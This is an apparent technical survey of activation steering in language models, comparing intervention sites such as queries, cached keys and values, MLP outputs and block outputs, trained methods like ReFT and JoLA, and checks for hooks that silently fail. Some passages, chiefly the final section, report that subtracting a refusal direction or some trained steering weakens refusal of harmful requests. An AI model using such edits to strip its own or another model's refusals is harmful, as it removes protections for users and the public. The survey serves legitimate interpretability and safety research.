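As an example, take two focus tokens with keys (4, 1) and (4, −1), and a tail token with key (0, 0). The differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1), so M has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first coordinate accounts for 16/17, or 94%, so SKOP removes only that one. A steering vector v = (−1, 2) becomes v′ = (0, 2). The score changes at α = 1, leaving out the division by √d_head, are:

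| Vector | First focus token | Second focus token | Tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (−1, 2) | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| v′ = (0, 2) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The original vector lowers attention to both focus tokens relative to the tail. The corrected vector mainly shifts attention from the second focus token to the first, and the average squared change in the gap falls from 20 to 4.

The code applies this correction to the query vectors only in the 20% of heads with the largest ratio of v M vᵀ to the squared length of v. Estimating M required one pass through 4,000 ordinary prompts and took under five minutes on one GPU.

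In the math test above, SKOP restored accuracy from 53% to 70% and cut the false claims of missing information from 11% to 1%. The power-seeking score barely changed (2.43 against 2.50). The table gives results from the larger comparison in Llama:

| Method | Corrigibility | True and informative | Grade-school math | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 46.1% | 75.2% | 66.3% |
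| Block output | 2.79 | 76.8% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Attention input | 3.01 | 81.6% | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| Queries | 3.22 | 66.1% | 22.5% | 34.2% |
| Queries with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

A careful user should expect smaller losses than these, because Luo and colleagues steered all layers and chose each strength to maximize the target behavior, without regard to other abilities. A lower strength would presumably have preserved more of the math ability at every site. Still, the results show that a method can get a good steering score while seriously damaging other abilities.

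Weaker steering alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Luo and colleagues shortened the vectors in the risky heads to the same length as the corrected ones, without changing their direction, the truthfulness score was almost the same as with SKOP (64.5% against 64.1%), but average accuracy on math and commonsense questions was only 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. SKOP also did better than turning off steering in those heads, which gave 58.2% on truthfulness and 56.6% on the math and commonsense questions.

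Long prompts are a harder test, because many irrelevant tokens compete for attention. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in up to 16,000 tokens of text and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 88.2% with SKOP, 72.6% with query steering and 55.7% with attention-input steering. SKOP also produced the quotation marks most often (71.6%). The test covers one model and one easy formatting task.

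The evidence from Gemma is less consistent. In the main comparison, plain query steering scored 1.93 for power-seeking and SKOP scored 2.25. In a separate test of SKOP's settings, plain steering scored 2.61. Against that score, SKOP's 2.25 would mean losing more than a third of the effect. Luo and colleagues also didn't test steering values, or queries and values together, which did best in Torop and colleagues' experiments. SKOP corrects only the query vector, so a developer could combine it with value steering, but the combination would need its own test.

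### Editing the cache once

While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A developer can let the model process a prompt, edit the cache once, and then let the model generate without further intervention. The edit affects every later token that attends to the changed entries.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used this to make models reason step by step:

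1. Write pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples, with the reasoning included in one prompt and only the final answers in the other.
2. Record the keys and values at the last prompt token in every layer, and average the differences between the two kinds of prompt.
3. Process a new prompt, then add the resulting vectors to the cached key and value of the corresponding token in every layer.
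4. Let the model write its answer as usual.

The method has separate strengths for keys and values, but the selected key strength was zero in nearly every experiment, so in practice it was a value edit. The value strengths ranged from 1 to 10, higher than those Torop and colleagues used for values. Higher strengths make sense for an edit at one token, because if that token gets 5% of the attention, an edit at strength 6 moves a later head output by only 0.3v.

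Belitsky and colleagues tested cache steering on six models of up to 8 billion parameters, using four sets of math, science and commonsense questions. Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and it beat residual-stream steering in 19. It beat a prompt that added "Let's think step by step" in only 13. The clearest effect was on the length of answers, which grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297 for Llama 3.1 8B. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also improved on a subset of difficult math problems, from 66.2% to 73.6%.

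They also tried to transfer specific reasoning styles to a model with 360 million parameters, using 20 test questions. The model adopted numbered steps and if-then chains in 95% of its answers and analogies in 90%. It stated a strategy and then gave a solution in only 35%, and often got stuck repeating the word "Strategy:". Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the intervention was too strong for this style, since they used the same strengths for every style.

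They argue that a one-time edit is more stable because the cached entries are fixed, so the changes can't build up from layer to layer. This is true of the edited token, but each new token reads the edited values in every layer and carries the result upward in its own residual stream, so some accumulation remains. Cache steering was also faster in their test, at about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for steering the residual stream. Most of this gap probably comes from the software that pauses the model at each step, not from the addition.

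### Editing the values of a whole cached text

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, stores facts as a ready-made cache, so that a model can use them without processing the text again. The same cache can carry a steering vector. Pustovit ran the model on examples of careful and careless code, subtracted one set of cached values from the other, and added the difference to the values of a new cache:

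new values = old values + α (values for careful code − values for careless code)

The outcome was the number of protective habits, such as error handling, in the model's answers to 15 coding tasks. The table gives average scores out of 9, using the best strength for each model:

| Layers edited | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
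| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| None, examples in the prompt instead | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Editing the middle third of the layers kept the full effect in Qwen and 80% of the gain in Llama. Editing the last third did almost nothing, which matches the pattern for the residual stream. But the difference between 2.27 and 2.47 is three points in total across 15 tasks. In another experiment at the same strengths, the careful-code vector scored only 1.27 in Qwen and 1.87 in Llama. Putting the examples in the prompt worked much better than any cache edit.

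Value edits can also interfere with facts in the cache. Pustovit tested this by giving Qwen facts through the cache and steering it toward a formal style. Qwen answered 72.5% of 200 questions correctly without steering and 73% at α = 0.7, but only 40.5% at α = 2, the strength that had worked best for code. Steering at α = 0.7 had only a small effect on style. Giving Qwen both the facts and the style instruction as text produced more formal answers than steering at α = 0.7, with 77.5% accuracy.

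### Why edited keys break the text

Pustovit first tried adding differences to both keys and values. At α = 1, only 27% of the outputs were valid code, whereas editing only the values at the same strength left all of them valid. The edits to the keys must have caused the damage, even though adding the same vector to every key can leave attention unchanged.

That cancellation needs an equal rise in every score, and editing the cache prevents it in three ways.

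Subtracting one text's cache from another's gives each token its own difference vector, so each token's attention score changes by a different amount. If one token's score rises by 5 relative to another's, the ratio of its attention weight to the other's is multiplied by about 148.

**New tokens keep their original keys.** Even a uniform edit to the cache would not apply to tokens that the model writes afterward. Suppose a new token has attention scores of 1 and 0 for two cached tokens and 0 for itself. Its attention weight on itself is 0.21. If an edit raises both cached scores by 5, that weight falls to 0.002.

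**The cached keys already include their positions.** Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 store each key after rotating it for its token's position. Suppose a difference δ comes from position i in an example text, and the code adds it to a key at position j. The score for the current token at position t then gains

α (R_t q) · (R_i δ) / √d_head

where R is the rotation for each position. This depends on the distance from t to i, although the edited token is at j. The added part therefore carries the wrong position. Pustovit blames this effect for the failure.

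Values avoid all three problems, because the model neither rotates them nor passes them through the softmax.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from rotation. Token-by-token differences would redirect attention even in a model without rotation. Small key edits can also be harmless. Belitsky and colleagues varied the key strength at their single token from 0 to 0.4, and accuracy changed only slightly. To isolate the effect of rotation, a researcher could undo it before subtracting the keys, add the differences, and then rotate the results to their correct positions. If the text still broke down, the uneven changes in attention scores would be enough to explain the failure.

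## When the intervention is trained instead of computed from averages

A difference-in-means vector is the same for every prompt. A researcher can instead train the change by gradient descent, which means freezing the model's weights, running it on example tasks and adjusting the change until the right answers become more likely. A trained change can still be a constant vector, but it can also be a function of the activation:

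h + f(h)

The site then determines f's input. Suppose two tokens have the same MLP output, (1, 0), but their streams before the MLP are (5, 0) and (0, 5). At the MLP output, f receives (1, 0) for both tokens, so it has to change them in the same way. At the block output, it receives (6, 0) and (1, 5), so it can treat them differently. Adding a constant vector at either site usually gives the same sum.

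### Where ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA act

*ReFT* (2024) trains a function that rewrites part of the residual stream. In this report's notation, its main version is

h + (hW + b − hRᵀ)R

The rows of R are a few learned directions at right angles to one another. The method replaces the stream's coordinates along these directions, hRᵀ, with hW + b and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It does this in chosen layers, at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

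The original ReFT paper describes a residual-stream intervention, and its example code selects the component "block_output", so ReFT acts at the block output. Later papers place it elsewhere. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) places it within the MLP layers, and *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (Adila and Cooper) places it at the MLP output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream.

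*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) changes the outputs of attention heads before the output projection. It first trains a scaling vector for every head and selects the 3% to 10% of heads with the longest scaling vectors. It then discards the scaling vectors and trains a constant vector to add to each selected head's output. Like a difference-in-means vector, these trained vectors are the same for every prompt.

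Lai and colleagues' own method, JoLA, also changes head outputs, by both scaling and adding:

(1 + g₁s) ⊙ o + g₂v

Here s and v are learned vectors, and g₁ and g₂ are gates between 0 and 1. A penalty on open gates closes most of them, so training also selects which heads to change. The scaling makes the change to each head depend on that head's own output, but not on any other activations.

Lai and colleagues tried training changes to bias terms, MLP layers, hidden states and attention heads, and found that changing the heads worked best. With 200 training examples per task, their method, JoLA, averaged 70.6% on commonsense questions in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.0% for ReFT and 56.2% for LoFiT. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small update to the weights, scored 66.6%.

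### Changing the MLP's input or its weights

Adila, Cooper and three colleagues then studied which site can best imitate fine-tuning, in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Most current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of its input x:

m = φ(x W_g) ⊙ (x W_u),  MLP output = m W_d

Here φ is a nonlinear function. Suppose fine-tuning changes the three matrices slightly. If we ignore products of small changes, the MLP output changes by

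m ΔW_d + [(x ΔW_g) ⊙ φ′(x W_g) ⊙ (x W_u) + φ(x W_g) ⊙ (x ΔW_u)] W_d

If a researcher leaves the weights alone and changes the input by Δx, the output changes by

[(Δx W_g) ⊙ φ′(x W_g) ⊙ (x W_u) + φ(x W_g) ⊙ (Δx W_u)] W_d

The bracketed terms have the same form and are equal if Δx W_g = x ΔW_g and Δx W_u = x ΔW_u, although a single vector Δx will rarely satisfy both equations exactly. The term m ΔW_d has no counterpart in the second formula because it comes from changing the directions that the neurons write to the residual stream, and a change to the input affects only how active the neurons are.

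Suppose an MLP has one neuron, with activation 3 and output direction (1, 0), so its output is (3, 0). Fine-tuning the direction to (1, 0.5) makes the output (3, 1.5). Changing the original MLP's input can change the activation, but the second number in its output stays at zero. Adding (0, 1.5) to the original output gives the fine-tuned output.

The limit is less strict in a real MLP, because thousands of neurons together can write in almost any direction. A large enough change to the input might have the same effect as the missing term at one token, but a small trained function would have to produce such a change at every token.

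### The case for the block output

A function at the MLP output can supply the missing term, but it doesn't take the rest of the residual stream as input. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, the researchers found that the MLP output vector of a small Llama model was 40% to 70% of the length of the block output vector, depending on the layer. They conclude that steering the MLP output covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes.

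That conclusion doesn't follow, because the lengths of vectors can't be read as shares of their sum. Two vectors of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles add up to a vector of length 5, so they are 60% and 80% as long as their sum. The measurement also gives the size of the MLP output, not how much fine-tuning changes it, and the code can add a vector of any size there.

The better argument for intervening at the block output is that it can contain information the MLP output lacks. If W_d were zero, the MLP would output zero for every token, so any function of that output would be constant, but a function of the block output could still respond to each token.

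It is less obvious that intervening on the block output can do everything that intervening on the MLP output can. For a linear change computed from the MLP output, the paper's theorem gives the error of the best linear approximation at the block output. The relative squared error is a weighted average of sin² θ, where the angles θ compare how the original change and the block output vary across the data.

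For example, suppose the activations are single numbers, the MLP outputs on two tokens are 1 and −1, and the change to imitate adds 1 and −1. If the stream before the MLP holds 2 and −2, the block outputs are 3 and −3, and adding a third of each reproduces the change exactly. If the stream holds 1 and 1, the block outputs are 2 and 0. The best imitation adds 1 and 0, which leaves an error of 50%.

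The imitation therefore works only if the block output still varies across tokens in the way the wanted change does. It is exact, for example, when the MLP outputs and the stream before the MLP lie in separate subspaces. The paper doesn't report the angles between these subspaces for a real model, so the theorem doesn't establish that the block output is always at least as good.

### How close it came to full fine-tuning

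The method that came out of this analysis adds a small trained function at the block output of every layer:

h + φ(h W₁) W₂

W₁ shrinks the stream to eight numbers and W₂ expands them again. The main tests leave out φ, which makes the function linear. The researchers compared it with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT on six tasks: BoolQ, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge (yes-or-no, commonsense and science questions), GSM8K and AQuA (math), and ListOps (long nested expressions). The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points:

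| Model | Block output | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | −2.2 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.7 | −1.7 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.9 | +0.8 | −4.7 |

Based on these results, the paper claims that its method comes within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. LoRA trained about ten times as many. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fourth model, the new method beat full fine-tuning on BoolQ, WinoGrande and ListOps.

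The averages make the match look closer than it was, because gains cancel losses. Llama 3.2 1B lost 2.0 points on BoolQ and gained 1.9 on WinoGrande. If we ignore the signs, its average gap was about one point.

The new method's advantage over ReFT can't come from the site, because both steer after the MLP output joins the stream, which is what Adila and Cooper credit for the advantage. The ReFT baseline changed only prompt tokens, either the last one or the first and last seven, while the new method isn't limited this way. Editing too few tokens could explain why ReFT scored 16.9 points lower on ListOps in Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, ReFT in all layers won 10.96% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, and the linear block-output method won 11.00%.

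The comparison with LoFiT has a similar problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single trained constant vector per layer at the block output averaged 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, and LoFiT averaged 9.2 below. Most of that difference comes from WinoGrande, where LoFiT scored 48.7%, about chance for a task with two options. The researchers applied LoFiT to every head instead of a selected few. Constants on all the heads in a layer can together add practically any constant vector to the residual stream, so the low score is probably due more to a problem in training than to a limit of intervening at the heads.

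The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't separate the choice of site from the decision to steer every layer.

### Constant vectors trained for reasoning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained constant vectors at the block output, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. These are average scores on six math tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
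|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Vector in the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector in the second-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| Vector in the best single layer | 40.1% |
| Vectors in all layers | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

Some of this gain comes from making the output less random. The untrained model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token.

The vector in the second-to-last layer worked mainly through the last layer's MLP and the unembedding matrix. When the researchers added it after the last layer's attention instead of before, the vector kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest of the gain in Qwen came through the values, as described earlier. In Llama, no single attention head accounted for the rest, but a vector trained at the position after attention did about as well as the original.

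The last-layer vector mostly made Qwen begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain.

Training the intervention made the choice of layer less important. Interventions at 25 of Qwen's 28 layers scored between 35% and 40%. But those at two neighboring layers near the end scored only 21%, which the researchers trace to the normalization at the input of a later layer.

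### MetaSteer adapts the attention projections

*MetaSteer* (September 2026) trains small updates to the query, key, value and output projection matrices in every layer. These are technically changes to weights, but they shift activations by an amount that depends on the context. If the normalized input is n and the update to the query matrix is AB, the query shifts by nAB, which differs from token to token. The key shifts also differ between tokens, so their effect on attention doesn't cancel as it can when every key shifts by the same constant.

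MetaSteer trains one set of updates per model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses covering many concepts, and it was tested on new concepts. On AxBench, where prompting had scored highest in the original tests, MetaSteer beat a plain prompt in all six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 1.55 against 1.32 on a two-point scale. The same updates serve every concept, so the model presumably still needs a prompt that names the concept. On a personality benchmark, MetaSteer roughly matched the best reference method. It also weakened refusal of harmful requests in some contexts.

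When the goal was to change the language or output format, MetaSteer's average shift pointed in a similar direction to a contrastive activation addition vector. The directions were less similar for concepts such as how to frame an argument. A constant vector may therefore be adequate for changing language or format but too simple for concepts like framing.

### Why heads did better in other experiments

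Most of the experiments in this section measured accuracy on tasks like those used in training. The persona and sycophancy studies that favored heads aimed to change one behavior with few side effects, a goal that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* doesn't examine in depth. Yin and colleagues did check whether Llama 2 7B Chat lost other abilities after training on TruthfulQA. On three other question sets, the model averaged 60.5% with LoFiT, 58.8% with LoRA and 60.0% without training. This is modest evidence that changing a few heads preserves other abilities, but the test didn't include ReFT.

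The experiments also used different amounts of training data. Lai and colleagues used 200 examples per task when they found that heads worked best, while the block-output experiments used between about 1,100 and 97,000. A method that changes only a few heads has less room to overfit a small dataset.

Training can also make up for a poor choice of site. Yin and colleagues trained vectors for differently chosen heads, always using 3% of them. The table gives average accuracy on one truthfulness task and two reasoning tasks:

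| Heads and vectors | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.3% | 37.3% | 39.7% |
| Chosen by probes, computed vectors | 48.8% | 45.4% | 48.6% |
| Random, trained vectors | 68.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| Chosen by probes, trained vectors | 70.2% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Chosen by LoFiT, trained vectors | 72.2% | 73.7% | 74.2% |

Trained vectors on random heads beat computed vectors on probe-selected heads by at least 20 points. Choosing the heads with LoFiT instead of at random added only three to five points. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly found that the choice of heads mattered less for trained interventions than for difference-in-means vectors.

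## Whether the choice carries over to another model

A site that works well in one model may work badly in another of the same size. *How Far Can You Steer?* applied contrastive activation addition to seven behaviors in four models and searched every layer of each. The table gives the layers with the strongest effect, numbered from zero, along with two numbers that matter for steering inside attention:

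| Model | Layers | Best layers | Relative depth | Heads per layer | Sets of keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 35–42% | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 39–52% | 32 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 42–48% | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 63–70% | 28 | 4 |

Someone who copied layer 13 from Llama 2 to Qwen would steer at least four layers too early. Using the same relative depth instead would give layer 11, which is even further off.

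Side effects differed between the models too. For each behavior and direction, the study chose a strength that was expected to lower scores by at most three percentage points on each of three ability tests, then checked it on new questions. In Qwen, 12 of 14 settings still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit, compared with 8 of 14 in Mistral. In open-ended tests, only Llama 3.1 produced steered answers that never ended.

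Even within one model family, the same layer number can fall at different relative depths, which can make comparisons misleading. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) counted the refusal-related autoencoder features that had a large enough effect at any tested strength. At layer 20, 88 of 100 did in Gemma 2 2B and 73 of 75 did in Gemma 2 9B, which the paper takes as a sign that the larger model responds more readily. But layer 20 is about 80% of the way through the smaller model and only halfway through the larger one. At layer 36 of the larger model, the count fell to 54 of 100, so relative depth could explain the difference between the models as well as size does.

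A new model also needs a new search for the steering strength, α. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts with vectors taken from probes. Llama 3.2 3B needed α values more than 20 times smaller than Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B.

### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5 7B, each set serves seven heads, so adding αv to the values adds it to seven head outputs at once. The residual stream then receives

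αv (W_O,₁ + W_O,₂ + … + W_O,₇)

where each W_O is one head's slice of the output projection. The heads can work against each other. Suppose two heads share a value that is a single number, and their slices turn a shift of 1 into (2, 0) and (−2, 1). A researcher who wants to raise the first coordinate could do so through the first head alone, but editing the shared value adds (0, 1) and leaves that coordinate unchanged.

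When several heads share the same values, steering a head's output still affects only that head. Adding a constant vector to that output at every token has the same effect as a value edit that reaches only that head. Each head also keeps its own queries, so query steering can still target single heads.

Code written for an older model can fail on a newer one without an error message. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value projection produces 8 value vectors of 128 numbers each per token, or 1,024 numbers in total, and four attention heads share each vector. A script that assumes 32 value vectors, as in Llama 2, will split the 1,024 numbers into 32 pieces of 32, so each piece will be a quarter of a shared vector.

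### Normalized outputs

Besides limiting the push, the extra normalization in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 makes steering one head change what the layer's other heads contribute. If steering adds a vector as long as the layer's whole attention output and at right angles to it, the original output shrinks to 71% of its usual size, ignoring the learned weights, whereas in Llama it would stay the same. A strength tuned on Llama's heads therefore has a different effect in Gemma, and raising it eventually removes the layer's other information instead of strengthening the push. Adding the vector after the normalization avoids both problems.

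### Layers with experts or several kinds of attention

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so it runs only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

MLP output = Σ pₑ Eₑ(x)  (over the chosen experts)

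Here Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e and pₑ is its weight. Adding a constant vector to this sum is still the same as adding it to the block output. But steering a single neuron in an expert has no effect at tokens that the router sends to other experts. Adding a vector to the residual stream also changes the router's input. If the last expert selected has a score of 2.0 and the next has 1.9, a vector that raises the second score by 0.2 swaps them. The layer's output can then change abruptly, so small changes in α may have uneven effects.

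Some models mix several kinds of attention. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole text. Query steering in a short-range layer can't bring in a fact from further back, however large α is. An edit to a prompt token's cached value also stops acting directly through those layers once the token is out of range. Other models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which has no softmax, so the weights need not add up to one. The earlier results about adding a constant to keys or values don't apply there.

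Even the residual stream can work differently between models. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) uses a design in which later layers attend over the outputs of earlier blocks and add the result back into the stream. A steering vector can then reach a late layer through both the running sum and this shortcut, which has a learned weight. Subtracting the vector a few layers later would therefore no longer fully undo the edit.

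### Persona heads in two larger models

Izawa and colleagues looked for persona heads, which they had found in a single layer of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in two larger models. Both had such heads, but in several layers:

| Model | Layers where steering attention raised the traits | Heads that raised traits when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 2, 7 and 8 (in layer 24) |
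| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27, 32, 39 | 10 and 22 |

In Qwen3, the best layer also depended on the trait.

Looking for a sharp change in the persona vector's direction located the important layer in the smaller models, but not in Gemma 3 or Qwen3. Gemma 3 had several sharp changes, which varied by trait, and Qwen3 had none, so finding the useful layers required steering each one. The score for ranking heads was also less reliable. In layer 24 of Gemma 3, it identified heads 7 and 8 but missed head 2, and in Qwen3 it only partly matched the effects of steering.

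Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models can spread a function over more layers. That is plausible, but the models differed in more than size. Gemma 3 has extra normalization and mixed attention, and Qwen3 uses fewer parameters per token than the 7-billion-parameter model in the original study. A cleaner test would compare larger and smaller models within a family that shares one design, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1.

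The extension also leaves open whether heads are still the better choice. Their main advantage in the smaller models was preserving coherence. In Gemma 3, coherence didn't fall even when the researchers steered a layer's whole attention output until the trait score reached its maximum. If they added the vector before the extra normalization, the normalization would have limited the size of the change. They didn't repeat the comparison with the residual stream in either model.

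Someone moving to a larger model should test attention outputs across the middle and later layers, and allow the selected heads to come from more than one of those layers.

### When the code changes nothing

Researchers usually steer with a hook, a function that runs whenever the part of the model it's attached to runs. The obvious place to attach it is the layer wrapper, the code that runs a layer's attention and MLP in order, but some models skip the wrapper when they generate output. The hook then never runs, no error appears, and the researcher may conclude that the behavior can't be steered at that layer.

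*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports this problem in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One of them, SmolVLA, alternates between a language model and a smaller network that generates movements. Its code calls each layer's attention and MLP directly, so a hook on the layer's wrapper has no effect.

Grant and colleagues could zero whole layers in X-VLA, but in SmolVLA they attached the hook to the MLP instead. Setting a layer's whole output to zero erases the residual stream, while setting the MLP output to zero removes only one contribution to it. In X-VLA, zeroing any one layer reduced the robot's success rate to 0%. In SmolVLA, zeroing one MLP at a time lowered the rate only from 74.8% to 71.0% on one group of tasks. These results don't show that SmolVLA is more robust, because the two interventions differ, as Grant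 and colleagues point out.

To check their hooks, they ran an intervention that should change nothing and confirmed that the output stayed the same. This catches code that disturbs the model by accident, but a hook that never runs would pass as well. The test also needs a change that must have an effect:

1. Run a fixed text without the hook, then with the hook at α = 0. The next-token scores should match.
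2. Set the layer's output to zero, or use a very large α. The scores should change drastically. If they are identical to the last digit, the hook isn't reaching the model.
3. Use a moderate α at one layer, record the residual stream as it enters the next layer, and subtract the same recording from the run without steering. For a vector added to the block output, the difference should be αv at every steered token and zero at the tokens before them.
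4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 while the model generates text, using the software that will run the final system. Some programs process the prompt and the generated tokens with different code.

With v = (3, −1) and α = 2, the difference in step 3 should be (6, −2), apart from rounding. A result of (0, 0) means the hook didn't run or its change was discarded, and (12, −4) means the code added the vector twice.

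The second step would also have flagged another of their models, ACT. Replacing its activations with those from a different task left the output completely unchanged. Grant and colleagues therefore don't count that result as evidence about how ACT works.

### Behaviors and prompts that resist steering

A working hook at a well-chosen layer doesn't guarantee control. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how much the effect varies between individual questions. They steered the residual stream on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of Qwen1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how the preference for the target answer changed as the steering strength α increased. On several sets, the preference fell for almost half the questions.

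Largely the same behaviors were easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77 between the models' average slopes. When the researchers added instructions to the prompts, the correlation was 0.59. So a behavior that is hard to steer in one model will probably be hard to steer in another, even though the best layer differs. But Tan and colleagues used a single layer per model for all 40 sets and steered only the residual stream. Some of the behaviors they call unsteerable might be steerable at another layer or in selected heads.

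Two measurements can help predict, before any steering runs, whether steering will work on a new model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering Llama 2 was more reliable when the differences within example pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Separation can be measured by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this kind track steering success across model families. These measures are better evidence about which behaviors will respond to steering than about which component to steer.

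Methods that depend on a few heads may transfer especially poorly. Gao and colleagues' head steering worked in three models but not in Llama. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* built its function vector from three heads in Qwen and one head in Llama, though the tasks also differed.

The broadest test comes from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They used up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. One method added function vectors to the stream. Another, called task vectors, replaced the stream's activation at one layer with one from a prompt that contained worked examples. They tried every layer and, for function vectors, eight numbers of heads and eight strengths. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given part of the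 accuracy that five worked examples produce:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they use the best result for each combination. Even so, some models didn't respond at any layer. The number of heads needed also varied widely. For capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no useful effect until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Chat models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors, so training the same model further can be enough to change which method works.

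Da Silva and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well steering worked and a model's architecture, including its number of layers, heads, and key and value sets. Architecture still determines what an edit does to the computation.

### How large the tested models are

Most comparisons between components use open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The widest comparison of sites within a layer, by Torop and colleagues, used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

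*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 23 concepts on Pythia models of different sizes. The average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but it leveled off after 2.8 billion. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, while results for smaller models varied more.

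Experiments on larger models have mostly varied the layer or tested a single method. Da Silva and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but both their methods changed the residual stream. The cache-steering test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama didn't compare components, and the layer-selection study on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen varied only which layers to steer. None of these experiments compared the residual stream with heads, MLP outputs or values with side effects held equal. Outside researchers can't run that comparison on the leading proprietary models, because they have no access to the activations.

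## Why safety-relevant behaviors may need a different site

A steering vector that fails on one prompt in fifty may do little harm if it is meant to make a model humorous, but that failure rate would be serious if the vector is meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, especially if users can search for the prompts on which it fails. Refusal might also involve more of the network than humor does, and steering for another trait can accidentally weaken refusal. Any of these differences could change which site is best, although most of the evidence comes from steering only the residual stream.

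### Whether refusal is spread across the network

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. Adding it makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it weakens the model's refusal of harmful ones. A single direction can still act through many later components, and Cheng and colleagues measured how many.

They treated the model from the steered layer onward as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. They used gradients to estimate how much of the steering effect each connection carried. Then they kept the most important connections and reset all the others to their values from the unsteered run. The share of the effect that survived is

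share = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

where m is how strongly the model prefers the steered run's next token to the unsteered run's. If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the kept connections, the share is 8.5/10, or 85%.

| Model | Connections from the steered layer on | Needed for 85% of the effect | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
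| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

In Gemma and Llama, a random set of connections twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect, so the selected connections matter more than the rest. But 10% of the connections can involve more than 10% of the components. Gemma has 99 heads and MLPs from the steered layer onward, so 900 connections average about nine per component. The 85% also measures next-token preferences along a response the steered model had already written, not how often the model would still refuse.

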